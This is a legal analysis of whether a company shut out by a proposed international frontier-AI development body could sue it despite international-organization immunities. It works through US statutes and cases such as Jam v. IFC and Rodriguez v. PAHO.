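# Suing an international AI project despite the immunities of international organizations

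## The proposed AI body and the law that would protect it

International organizations, such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the physics laboratory CERN, are bodies that governments set up by treaty to work together. Most of them have immunity from suit, which stops courts from hearing even a valid claim against them, such as one from an unpaid supplier or a dismissed employee.

Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed a new international organization that would develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems on behalf of its member states. In some versions, this AI body would be the only lawful developer of frontier systems. Other versions would legally allow private companies to develop them too, but would leave those companies short of chips. Either way, some company would lose much of its business, and companies in that position usually sue. Whether a court would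 hear the suit depends largely on the body's immunity. No such body exists, so the evidence comes from suits against existing international organizations and from the wording of the laws that protect them. American law matters most because many of the leading AI firms are American.

### What the proposals would do to a private firm

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility, established by international treaty, with a monopoly on advanced AI. It would be illegal for anyone else to train a model above a set limit, which the paper suggests should be 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twenty times as many, based on an estimate in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Signatory governments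 would order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs and would control the supply of AI chips. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

Hausenloy and colleagues left aside how legislatures would write and enforce such a ban. That is a large omission for a lawsuit, because under this plan national governments pass the ban and cloud providers carry it out. The AI body does research and does not itself exclude anyone, so a firm that sued it might well have picked the wrong defendant.

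Belfield's own plan is a gentler one, a partnership led by the United States, with democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and with private companies as investors and contractors. The computing clusters would be on American soil, American security agencies would guard them, and the US government would probably make the final decisions. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow with each generation of chips, and eventually "fold in" the remaining private projects. Belfield is explicit that this would happen without a ban. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later only to the partnership, while licensed firms could have them once the next generation arrived. Companies outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on models made by others.

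Belfield expected companies to oppose a purely state-run project that kept them from the frontier. One argument for making them partners is that willing partners are less likely to delay the government with lawsuits. But a firm that missed out on the partnership, or disliked its terms, would have a different kind of complaint from a firm under MAGIC. Courts often treat something any company does, such as buying chips, very differently from something only a government can do, such as outlawing a training run.

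Belfield's partnership may also not be an international organization. Its closest model is the program that built the F-35 fighter, which operates through agreements among defence ministries and contracts with Lockheed Martin. An arrangement like that has no separate legal existence and so no immunity of its own; a firm would have to sue the American government or the contractors. Belfield also mentions Intelsat, the satellite venture, which was a true treaty organization for decades. The immunity question arises in full only if the members choose a form like Intelsat's.

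Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supposes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap. One candidate condition is the creation of a global AI development project, which the signatories could restrain as needed while everyone else stayed under the original limit. Finke is not very hopeful about this option, because the project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination and could grow powerful relative to any single member state. The paper instead recommends a five-year agreement, with a new organization to work out the conditions for relaxing it. The scenario still matters for an excluded firm, because the cap would at first apply to every developer, and the firm's grievance would begin when another developer received an exemption and it did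 not.

### How far governments have gone

The closest thing to a joint government laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. The lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

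The lab's founders present it as an addition to Europe's AI companies, which they intend to keep supporting. They have chosen an existing legal form, the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which EU law provides for joint projects between member states, so the project involves no new treaty.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. China describes WAICO's aims as international cooperation and global governance (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), which makes it a forum rather than an AI developer.

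Two months later the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Mandatory tests could delay a company's product, but inspectors do not compete with the firms they inspect. None of these steps would reserve frontier development for a joint body. In July 2026, Finke described efforts towards a limiting agreement as "still in very early stages".

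### What an excluded firm would ask for

If governments did go further, an excluded firm would probably want four things from a court, and the legal obstacles to each would differ.

An injunction would be the most valuable remedy for the firm. It could order the project to stop enforcing the exclusion, for example, or to stop buying up a whole generation of chips. The organization's members would resist this remedy hardest, since it would put a national judge in charge of an international project. Damages would be less intrusive. The firm would ask for lost profits and the value of data centres it could no longer use as intended. It might prefer access, meaning a share of the chips, a licence to the finished models or a place among the project's contractors. It would also want documents, such as the minutes of the meeting where it was excluded or the safety tests that supposedly justified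 the decision. In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand such documents from the other before trial, and a firm may want them even when it is unlikely to win.

### Why organizations have immunity

An international organization has no territory, so its offices, staff and bank accounts are always under some state's jurisdiction. Without immunity, that state's courts could give orders to a body that belongs to all the members. Courts in different countries could also rule differently on the same decision. The usual justification for immunity, which lawyers call functional necessity, is that an organization should have the immunity it needs to do its job. The UN Charter follows this approach by granting the United Nations the immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes.

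The argument would be strong for an AI body whose members include rival powers. If both China and the NATO countries sign, as Finke assumes, China would be unlikely to fund a project that a judge in California could halt, and the United States would be just as unlikely to fund one that a judge in Shanghai could halt.

Immunity may leave outsiders, such as an injured company, with nowhere to bring a claim. Someone whom a foreign government has wronged can at least try that government's own courts, but an international organization usually has no court open to the public.

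Which suits can proceed against an organization depends on its type of immunity. Absolute immunity covers every suit unless the organization consents to be sued. It can give this consent, called a waiver, in its charter, in a contract or for a single case. The United Nations has absolute immunity under a 1946 convention. Restrictive immunity has listed exceptions, chiefly for commercial activity. It developed in the law on foreign states as governments went into shipping, banking and manufacturing, and their trading partners objected that states engaged in trade should have to pay their debts as merchants do. The US State Department adopted the restrictive view in 1952.

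An exception to immunity for commercial activity can affect an international organization more than it affects a state. A state's commerce is secondary to governing, but some organizations exist to do work that looks commercial. A development bank lends money, for example, and an AI body might sell access to its models. The exception could then expose such an organization's central work to lawsuits, which functional necessity was supposed to prevent.

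### Where the AI body's immunity would come from

The members could write immunity into the founding treaty and would be free to choose absolute immunity, a list of exceptions, or a special tribunal for outsiders. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and its effect in court varies even among those states. In the United States, some treaty provisions bind judges directly, while others have no effect in court until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

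A headquarters agreement is a second treaty, between the organization and the state that hosts it, that sets out the organization's legal position there. It typically bars local police from the buildings, exempts the organization from taxes, lets foreign staff into the country and confirms immunity in the local courts. The United Nations has had one with the United States since 1947. The host's promises bind only its own courts, so location matters a good deal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested putting MAGIC in a neutral place such as Singapore, but Singapore's promises would not protect it from a suit in San Francisco. Belfield's clusters would be in the United States, so the host would also be the country where a suit is most likely.

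The remaining source of immunity is national statute, which is often decisive for an American plaintiff because it applies even where the treaties do not address immunity or have no direct effect.

### The International Organizations Immunities Act, step by step

Congress passed the International Organizations Immunities Act (IOIA) in December 1945, as the United Nations was getting started. The definition in the U.S. Code, under *"International organization" defined; authority of President*, covers public international organizations in which the United States participates under a treaty or an Act of Congress. The Act of Congress may either authorize participation or appropriate money for it, so an AI body would not necessarily need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress can also extend the IOIA to bodies outside the definition, as it did in 2010 for two international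 offices in Bosnia and Kosovo. WAICO would need a similar act as long as the United States stays out of it.

Participation does not bring an organization under the IOIA unless the President also designates it by executive order. Harry Truman designated the United Nations in February 1946, less than two months after the Act became law. Presidents have since designated dozens of other organizations, including fisheries commissions and an international coffee body. They have also designated INTELSAT, the European Space Agency and the fusion project ITER, whose work is closer to running an AI laboratory. The President may withhold or withdraw any of the Act's privileges in light of what the organization does. Interpol, the international police organization, received limited privileges in 1983, and two later orders revised them.

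After designation, the organization can make contracts, own property and sue, so far as its founding instrument allows. An AI body could therefore sue a company that had stolen its models. The central provision on suits against the organization is in the U.S. Code, under *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*. It gives the organization, its property and its assets the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments, except where the organization expressly waives that immunity for a particular proceeding or in a contract.

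The International Organizations Immunities Act gives international organizations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. When the Act passed in 1945, foreign governments had nearly absolute immunity in American courts. Their immunity is now restrictive, which means they can be sued over some commercial activities. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that international organizations get the immunity foreign governments have today.

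A separate provision of the IOIA bars anyone from confiscating an organization's property, or from searching it without the organization's express waiver. It also makes the organization's archives inviolable, with no stated exception for commerce. An excluded firm might thus persuade a court to hear its case and still be unable to compel the body to hand over its minutes or test results. Suing the director personally would not help either, since the Act also protects officers and employees for what they do in their official capacity, unless the organization waives that protection.

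### The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act

The law that the IOIA borrows is the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA). It starts from a presumption that a foreign state is immune, and then lists exceptions. A plaintiff who cannot fit the claim into one of them loses at the outset, however strong the evidence of wrongdoing. The exceptions cover:

- waiver, whether explicit or implied;
- commercial activity with a defined link to the United States;
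- certain claims over property that a state has taken in violation of international law;
- rights in real estate in the United States, or in property there that came by inheritance or gift;
- injury, death or damage to property in the United States through a wrongful act;
- agreements to arbitrate, and the awards that result;
- certain maritime claims over ships and cargo;
- counterclaims, where the state itself has gone to court;
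- state-sponsored terrorism, for states that the US government has listed as sponsors;
- injury in the United States from an act of international terrorism.

Few of these exceptions would help an excluded AI firm. The exception for wrongful acts does not cover discretionary policy decisions or claims for interference with contract rights, which would probably include a claim over chips the firm had ordered but someone else took. The arbitration exception requires an agreement, which a company outside the project is unlikely to have. Unless the body's charter contains a waiver, the firm would have to rely mostly on the commercial activity exception in an American court.

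A firm that won damages against the AI body would still have to find property it could lawfully seize. The FSIA protects a foreign state's property separately from the state itself. A creditor can generally seize only property in the United States that the state uses for commercial activity there, and only if further conditions are met. The IOIA gives an international organization's assets the same immunity as a foreign government's, so these limits would also protect the AI body's assets.

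## Jam v. International Finance Corporation: suits over commercial activity

*Jam v. International Finance Corp*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2019, arose from a coal-fired power plant on the coast of Gujarat, in western India. Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power, built the plant at an estimated cost of $4.14 billion. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that finances private companies in developing countries, lent the subsidiary $450 million in 2008. The IFC is based in Washington and has about 185 member countries, including the United States and India.

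Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted the loan's history in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2020). Before lending, the IFC recognized that the plant could do serious and even irreversible damage. It therefore wrote an environmental and social action plan into the loan agreement and kept the right to inspect the site and to withdraw its support if the company ignored the plan. The IFC and the company negotiated the loan in Mumbai, the IFC's board approved it in Washington, and the two sides signed it in India.

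In April 2015 a group of local fishermen and farmers, a fishworkers' union and a village government sued the IFC, but not the power company, in the federal court in Washington. According to their complaint, warm water from the plant's cooling system had killed off the marine life they depended on, and seawater had seeped into the groundwater, making it unusable for irrigation. Coal reached the plant on an open-air conveyor from nine miles away, and dust and ash settled on homes, crops and fish laid out to dry. They accused the IFC of negligence, negligent supervision, nuisance and trespass. They also claimed breach of contract, arguing that the environmental terms of the loan existed for their benefit. They wanted injunctions or, failing that, damages.

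The villagers had better evidence than most plaintiffs at this stage. The IFC's own ombudsman had audited the project, found that the company had not complied with the action plan, and criticized the IFC for inadequate supervision. This evidence did not help them, because the courts spent the next seven years deciding whether anyone could sue the IFC.

### The immunity of 1945 or the immunity of today

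The villagers first lost in 2016 because of *Atkinson v. Inter-American Development Bank* (1998), in which a woman tried to collect part of her former husband's wages from the bank that employed him. That case was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, where many international organizations have their headquarters. The court held that the bank was immune because it read "same immunity" in the IOIA to mean the nearly absolute immunity of 1945. The President can reduce an organization's immunity, so the judges inferred that any updating was the President's job. They also noted that Congress had considered an exception for commercial activities in 1945 and dropped it.

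In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2017), three judges of the D.C. Circuit applied *Atkinson* to the villagers' suit. One of them, Judge Pillard, did so only because she had to follow precedent. She pointed out that a company could sue Canada in an American court over a commercial dispute, but not the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, whose only members are Canada and the United States. By acting together, two governments could therefore gain an immunity that Canada did not have alone. Another appeals court had already rejected *Atkinson* in a software supplier's suit against the European Space Agency.

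In a short 2018 order in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement over which immunity the IOIA confers. It declined to consider whether the IFC had waived that immunity, which left the lower court's answer to that question in place.

The villagers won by seven votes to one in February 2019, with Justice Kavanaugh taking no part. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion relied mostly on the Act's wording. He reasoned that Congress could easily have granted "absolute immunity" or tied the immunity to the law on a particular date. Elsewhere in the Act, it made organizations' property "immune from search" without comparing them to anyone. For lawsuits, it gave them the same immunity as foreign governments, and Roberts thought wording like this normally means that when one side's immunity changes, so does the other's. The Civil Rights Act of 1866,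 for example, gives all citizens the "same right" to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts read that as guaranteeing whatever rights white citizens have at the time.

Roberts also relied on a rule of interpretation already familiar in 1945. Under that rule, a statute that cites another statute by title or section number adopts that text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted, while a statute that refers to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it develops. "Immunity enjoyed by foreign governments" is a general subject. Roberts read the President's power as a way to adjust the immunity of one organization at a time, which is compatible with a general rule that changes. The State Department had taken the same view since 1977, shortly after Congress passed the FSIA.

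Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, thought the statute's text could not settle the case, because "as is enjoyed" could refer to the immunity foreign governments had in 1945 or to the immunity they have when a suit is brought. He looked instead to Congress's purpose in 1945. The United States had just joined several organizations that expected complete immunity, including UNRRA, a relief agency that was shipping food and clothing to people in liberated Europe. American participation depended on UNRRA spending about two-thirds of its budget on goods and services in the United States, and nearly everything it did there involved a contract. Breyer doubted that Congress would have given such an organization immunity for its contracts and let a later change in the law on foreign states take it away.

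Breyer also thought the analogy with states was poor, because an organization's whole mission may count as commercial. If one member's courts could apply their own liability rules to that mission, they would shape policy for all the members. The old reading allowed some flexibility, because the President could withdraw immunity from an organization that did not deserve it. Under the majority's reading, he argued, only Congress could restore immunity to an organization that needed it, by passing a new statute.

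The IFC had also predicted that foreign plaintiffs would flood American courts with suits over the core work of development banks. Roberts called these concerns "inflated". He wrote that the IOIA sets only a default, and that an organization's members can give it more immunity in its charter, as the International Monetary Fund's members did. The IFC's charter contains no such clause. He also expected the exception for commercial activity to be narrow in practice. Some development lending, such as conditional loans to governments, might not be commercial. Even when the lending is commercial, a plaintiff must show that the activity has a link to the United States and that the suit is based on it. The government's lawyer had expressed "serious doubts" to the justices that the villagers could do so.

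Many treaty clauses are not self-executing, meaning they have no effect in an American court until Congress acts, and this weakens the point about charters. Breyer raised this problem, and it arose three years later in the D.C. Circuit's *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022). PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, relied on the WHO's constitution, which promises whatever immunities are "necessary" for the organization's work. The judges found that standard too general to apply. The constitution also leaves the details to a separate agreement, which the United States never ratified.

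The UN Charter uses almost the same formula. The United Nations relied on the IOIA for immunity in the United States until 1970, when the country joined the 1946 convention and the UN gained directly enforceable absolute immunity there. If the founders of an AI body wanted more than the default immunity, they would therefore have to write a clear rule of absolute immunity and probably ask Congress to enact it.

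### Commercial activity and the core of a suit

After 2019, the villagers still had to fit their case into an exception. The commercial activity exception has three limbs. An organization has no immunity from a suit "based upon":

- a commercial activity that it carries on in the United States;
- an act in the United States in connection with its commercial activity elsewhere;
- an act outside the United States, in connection with its commercial activity elsewhere, that causes a direct effect in the United States.

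An activity counts as "carried on" in the United States only if it has substantial contact with the country. The villagers relied on the first two limbs. The third covers people who feel the effects in the United States, and the villagers felt them elsewhere.

Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. In the leading case, *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina had put off repaying its bonds. Governments issue bonds for public reasons, but private borrowers issue them too, so the activity was commercial. By the same logic, a contract to buy army boots or even bullets is commercial, although only states equip armies. Under *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a state acts commercially when it uses only powers that private citizens also have, and as a sovereign when it uses powers peculiar to states. The same test applies to international organizations,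 so the goal of reducing poverty does not make a loan non-commercial.

The requirement that a suit be "based upon" commercial activity has caused plaintiffs more trouble. Courts look for the gravamen, the conduct at the core of the suit. In *Nelson*, a Saudi state hospital recruited Scott Nelson in the United States. He alleged that Saudi officials detained and tortured him after he reported safety defects at the hospital. The recruitment was commercial and took place in the United States, but it gave him no claim by itself. His suit was based upon the alleged detention and torture, which were not commercial and took place in Saudi Arabia.

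The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a railway accident in *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015). An American bought a rail pass from an agent in the United States, then fell from a platform in Austria, where a train crushed her legs. She argued that the sale of the pass was an essential element of her claim against the Austrian state railway. The Court answered that the sale alone was not wrongful. She and Nelson had both also claimed that the defendant failed to warn them while they were still in the United States. The Court treated these claims as clever drafting, because almost any injury abroad could be recast as a failure to warn at home. In a footnote in *Sachs*, it left open whether conduct in the United States might count for more in other kinds of cases.

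### Why the villagers still lost

Back in the trial court, the IFC argued that the gravamen was always the last act that injured the plaintiff, no matter who did it. The villagers argued that it could only be something the defendant itself had done, which meant the lending decisions in Washington.

In February 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both the IFC's rule and the villagers' rule. The IFC's rule would have protected organizations from every negligence claim in which something else went wrong abroad before the injury. Judge Bates gave the example of IFC technicians who control the plant's cooling from a computer in the United States and carelessly start a fire. Injured workers in India might well have a suit based on that American conduct. The villagers' rule, however, left out the plant, without which they had no complaint. Bates concluded that the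 core of the case was the IFC's failure to make sure that the plant was designed, built and run with due care. That failure occurred mostly in India, where the IFC had made site visits and signed the agreement, and the complaint included only a few general statements about decisions in Washington. Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether the IFC's lending was commercial.

The villagers then proposed an amended complaint with more detail about the IFC's decision to invest and about the officials in Washington who monitored the project and kept paying out the loan as conditions got worse. In August, Bates refused to let them file it and moved closer to the IFC's position, in a second U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruling also called *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2020). He now held that the gravamen of a typical case is the conduct that actually injured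 the plaintiff, even if it was the conduct of someone the plaintiff has not sued. In this case, that conduct was the construction and operation of the plant, mostly by the power company. If the villagers had also sued that company, the case would clearly have been based on conduct in India, and Bates did not think they should be able to bring it in Washington by leaving the company out.

He did allow for exceptions, such as a case where an organization made a fatally defective drug in the United States and another body sold it abroad. Both might then be equally responsible, and a court would have to weigh the American conduct against the foreign conduct. He also said he was somewhat uneasy about the law he was applying, because the commercial activity exception might "largely swallow" the immunity of organizations based in the United States.

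The villagers' appeal ended in July 2021 with the D.C. Circuit's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), which compared them to the passenger in *Sachs*. The judges accepted for the sake of argument that nobody would have built the plant without the IFC's money, but this made no difference because paying out the loan would have wronged no one if the plant had done no harm. The villagers also argued that the exception's phrase "by the foreign state" excludes anything a third party did. The judges answered that a court must first determine what the suit is based upon. In a concurring opinion, Judge Randolph added that most companies make their big decisions at headquarters, so a general allegation about decisions there cannot turn a foreign injury into a domestic case.

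The Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case a second time, so the villagers never received a hearing on the pollution, despite having won a landmark ruling on immunity.

So far, Roberts's forecast looks more accurate than the IFC's, at least for suits by people whom a borrower has harmed abroad. But the IFC was protected in *Jam* mainly because someone else ran the plant and the plant was in India. Neither fact would protect an organization that dealt directly with a company in the United States, as an AI body might if it bought up chips in California.

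### The waiver that was not a full waiver

The villagers had another argument that did not depend on commercial activity in the United States. The IFC's charter allows lawsuits against it in any member country where it has an office, has appointed an agent to receive legal papers, or has issued or guaranteed securities. The clause bars suits by members and anyone acting for them, but sets no other limit on who may sue or for what. The D.C. Circuit conceded in 2017 that the clause, read literally, "would seem to include a categorical waiver".

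The same court had earlier read these words broadly. In *Lutcher v. Inter-American Development Bank* (1967), a company that had borrowed from the bank sued to enforce the loan agreement, and the court held that an identical clause in that bank's charter waived immunity. In *Mendaro v. World Bank* (1983), an employee whom the World Bank had dismissed sued over sexual harassment and discrimination. The clause had no exception for employees, but the court "read a qualifier into it", as the D.C. Circuit (2009) later put it in *Osseiran v. International Finance Corporation*. The judges reasoned that an organization would not give up immunity without getting a corresponding benefit that furthers its goals.

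In practice the test favours business partners. Lenders and borrowers might refuse to deal with a bank they cannot sue, so the bank benefits from letting them sue. The judges saw no similar benefit in suits by employees, which would only disrupt the bank's management. Courts later let a potential investor and an unpaid consultant sue under the test, but not the former wife in *Atkinson*.

The villagers argued that the IFC would also benefit from their suit. It requires broad community support before it funds a project, and people may not support a risky power plant if they have no recourse when the IFC ignores its own standards. The judges in 2017 agreed that this was a benefit of a kind, and called the word "benefit" "something of a misnomer". They still ruled against the villagers, because a claim about the IFC's core operations would threaten its freedom to set policy, and every loan to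 a developing country could end in a lawsuit in Washington. They also worried that if plaintiffs could use reports like the ombudsman's audit as evidence, organizations would have a strong reason to stop writing them.

Judge Pillard would have abandoned the test. She thought an organization's charter was better evidence of its long-term interests than what its lawyers argue once it is sued. If there was a danger of too many lawsuits, in her view, the IFC's own charter had created it by allowing them. She also thought the test had it backwards in favoring business partners, because a company that deals with an organization can ask for a waiver in its contract, while a farmer living next to a power plant has no chance to bargain.

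Her criticism is persuasive, especially on the text of the clause, but *Mendaro* remains the law in the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court had not addressed the question, so when the case returned in 2021, the D.C. Circuit considered itself bound by its 2017 ruling. The test now matters less to companies with a contract dispute, which can often rely on the commercial activity exception instead. It still matters a good deal to outsiders, since a company that an organization's founders chose to leave out would struggle to show that its lawsuit benefits the organization.

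### Suppliers barred from a bank's projects

Of these cases, the D.C. Circuit's *Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022) most closely resembles an excluded company's complaint. Noah Rosenkrantz and Christopher Thibedeau had been executives of GreenLine, which supplied customs products to Barbados under contracts with the bank. The bank later investigated them for prohibited practices, which include fraud and corruption. It barred the two men, and a company Thibedeau had since founded, from its projects for four to ten years. An internal appeal reduced Rosenkrantz's ban from ten years to eight.

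The plaintiffs sued while that appeal was pending and asked the court to halt the proceedings. They believed the bank had collected nearly 300,000 pages of records from a company that had taken over GreenLine's business, and they objected that it had shared only a fraction of them. They also claimed the bank had prejudged their guilt by announcing a settlement with a successor company before they had filed their defence. Their lawyers presented these complaints mainly as breach of contract, because governments and organizations that break contracts are usually acting commercially.

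The judges went by the complaint's substance rather than its label. It challenged the fairness of the bank's disciplinary procedure and hardly concerned any promise in the contracts. They held that running the procedure was a sovereign activity. Private employers and customers also investigate misconduct, but normally only by people with whom they have a contract. The bank's power came from its charter, and it could punish anyone involved in a project it financed, including people who had never signed anything with it. Other development banks, governments and private companies might then refuse to work with those people too. The judges said this influence could extend to the "total exclusion of a particular party from the market", and they considered it a power peculiar to sovereigns.

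They also rejected the waiver argument, although they admitted that fair treatment by a court might reassure potential suppliers. They thought the burden on the bank outweighed this benefit, because anyone under investigation could delay the bank by suing in one member country after another, and the courts might disagree with each other.

This precedent is awkward for a company that complains of being shut out, because the more complete the exclusion, the more it resembles an act of government. But the ruling does not make every refusal to deal a sovereign act. The bank was policing the use of its own funds under a duty in its charter, much as governments bar dishonest contractors. Private companies turn down suppliers and customers all the time, and an organization that merely did the same would have a harder time claiming immunity.

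### Money that moved through Washington

In *Rodriguez*, decided about two months before *Rosenkrantz*, the plaintiffs brought a claim that avoided the villagers' problem. Brazil wanted foreign doctors for Mais Médicos ("More Doctors"), a programme serving poor communities, and Cuba offered to send thousands. Brazilian officials preferred not to sign an agreement directly with Cuba because their Congress would have had to approve it, so PAHO, headquartered in Washington, became the intermediary.

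Four of the doctors escaped to the United States and sued PAHO in 2018 on behalf of about 3,500 others. They alleged that Cuba had forced them to take part, restricted their movements and contact with relatives, and kept most of their pay. According to the complaint, Brazil paid the money into PAHO's Citibank account in Washington. PAHO passed 85% to Cuba and 10% to the doctors, and kept 5%.

American trafficking law separately prohibits obtaining forced labour, transporting people for it, and knowingly benefiting from a venture that uses it. The trial judge found PAHO immune from the claims about obtaining and transporting the doctors. He let the claim about financial benefit go ahead, along with the part of a racketeering claim that rested on the same conduct.

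PAHO argued on appeal, much as the IFC had, that moving money for a fee is ordinary business and became wrongful only because of what happened in Cuba or Brazil. It also wanted the court to find one gravamen for the whole lawsuit, which would surely have been the forced labour. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in March 2022. It read *Sachs* as allowing a separate gravamen for each claim. This claim rested on a financial benefit that Congress had made unlawful in itself, and PAHO had allegedly received, forwarded and kept the money through an account in Washington. The villagers in *Jam* could point to no similar wrong in the loan itself. Okeke (2022), in *Human Trafficking and the "Commercial Activity" exceptions to International Immunities*, saw the decision as expanding the exception.

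The difference between the two cases is small. The doctors also have to prove forced labour abroad, since without it PAHO's 5% would have been a lawful fee. But unlike the villagers, they had a statute directed at the organization's own part in the scheme. A plaintiff who can find such a law, and conduct in the United States that breaks it, has a much better chance than one who alleges general carelessness at headquarters.

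The 2022 ruling decided only that the doctors' allegations would be enough if true. PAHO then filed a second motion to dismiss, this time disputing the facts. It now said that none of the Brazilian money had ever entered the United States or an American bank account. It also described the 5% as a way to recover the costs of supporting the programme, which it said was closer to a sovereign activity than a commercial one. The doctors asked for documents to test these claims. The two sides negotiated for nearly two years without success, and in August 2024 the trial judge ordered PAHO to comply with ten requests for documents, answer two written questions and let the doctors' lawyers question one of its officials under oath. PAHO appealed again instead of complying.

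Most defendants have to wait until the end of a case to appeal, but an international organization can appeal as soon as a judge denies it immunity, because immunity is supposed to spare it the trial as well as the judgment. In *Ramona Matos Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*, decided on 14 August 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) sought the same right for orders to hand over evidence about immunity. The D.C. Circuit refused, at least where a court has already found the complaint adequate, the organization has chosen to contest the facts, and the evidence concerns those facts. The judges wrote that answering such requests is "part of the bargain". An organization can still appeal immediately if a judge orders a search for evidence without first finding a plausible exception to immunity.

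The Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explained that the ruling also applies to foreign states. The post, whose author had joined a brief supporting the doctors' position, called it "a triumph of common sense". The ruling should remove one source of delay, and it gives plaintiffs a way to obtain documents from an organization that disputes their account, but they can ask only about facts that bear on immunity. In this case, those are mainly the bank accounts, the fee and the people in Washington who ran the programme.

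The case has gone back to the trial judge, nearly eight years after the doctors sued. If PAHO's bank records show that the money never passed through the United States, the theory that succeeded in 2022 will probably fail. If the judge rules for the doctors, PAHO can appeal again before any court considers whether they were forced to work.

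## The Board of Peace and UNRWA: who can grant or remove immunity

In the suits against the IFC and PAHO, both sides accepted that the IOIA covered the organization and argued about how far its protection went. Two more recent episodes concern the more basic question of who decides whether an organization has any immunity. In January 2026, President Trump issued an executive order granting immunity to the Board of Peace, which he chairs. Nine months earlier, his Justice Department had told a federal court that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, was not entitled to immunity.

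### The order designating the Board of Peace

Trump promoted the Board of Peace as a peace-building organization for Gaza and possibly for other conflicts. He designated it under the IOIA on 16 January 2026, six days before he signed its charter at Davos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (2026), has only two operative sentences, one designating the Board and the other preserving any immunity it may get from other laws. Trump introduced them with a finding that the Board is an organization "in which the United States participates within the meaning of" the Act. He did not mention a treaty or any statute other than the IOIA.

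In *Executive Order 9698* (Office of the Federal Register, 1946), Harry Truman expressly declared that the United States participated under a treaty or an Act of Congress in the organizations he was designating, as the IOIA requires. Trump's finding, by contrast, includes this requirement only by referring to the IOIA.

Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) found no treaty or statute that would satisfy the requirement. Trump "formally ratified" the charter on the day he signed it, without sending it to the Senate. No spending law since the start of his administration mentioned the Board, and apparently no other statute did either. The administration might believe that a more general law implicitly authorized participation, but the order does not identify one.

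Earlier presidents usually had more legal authority to cite. Before Ronald Reagan designated Interpol in 1983, government lawyers relied on two statutes that named it, one on membership and one on dues. The 2007 order for the fusion project ITER also cited two statutes. But a 2015 order for the International Renewable Energy Agency cited nothing beyond the IOIA and the President's general powers, so the missing citation does not prove much by itself, and the real problem is that there is no statute to cite.

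Trump also signed the order too early. IRIS, a French institute for international affairs, pointed out that the charter took effect on 22 January, so Trump had found that the United States was participating in an organization that did not yet exist. He could fix this by signing the order again, but only Congress or the Senate could fix the other defect.

The United States may still have joined the Board lawfully. According to Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026), the President could plausibly join on his own authority, because the charter makes funding voluntary and does not oblige members to take part in any mission. The United States had joined the International Solar Alliance on similar terms in 2021 without congressional approval. But a President may be able to join an organization without making it eligible for designation. This could easily happen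 to an AI body that governments set up in a hurry by executive agreement. Congress would then have to authorize or fund participation, or extend the IOIA to the body by name, as it has done for the African Union and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

The order also has no effect outside the United States. Under its charter, the Board must arrange immunity separately in each place where it works. In June 2026, *Donald Trump's Gaza Board of Peace plans sweeping legal immunity framework* in The Jerusalem Post reported on a leaked draft that would protect the Board from proceedings in Gaza's courts.

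### Whether a plaintiff could attack the designation

Just Security warned that doubts about the order could invite lawsuits, including from people with political grievances against the Board. If a contractor sued the Board in Washington and the Board claimed immunity, the contractor could answer that the designation is void because the Board falls outside the IOIA's definition of an international organization. Trump's order contains the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it against the United States, but the contractor would not need that right because it would be relying on a limit that Congress put in the Act.

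The government would probably reply that judges should not second-guess a President's finding on foreign affairs. That argument would be stronger if the finding were about facts, such as what the Board does in Gaza. But whether a statute authorizes American participation is a question of law, which a judge can answer by reading the statutes. If the President's finding were enough, Congress's condition would have no effect. The contractor therefore seems to have the better argument, although it is untested.

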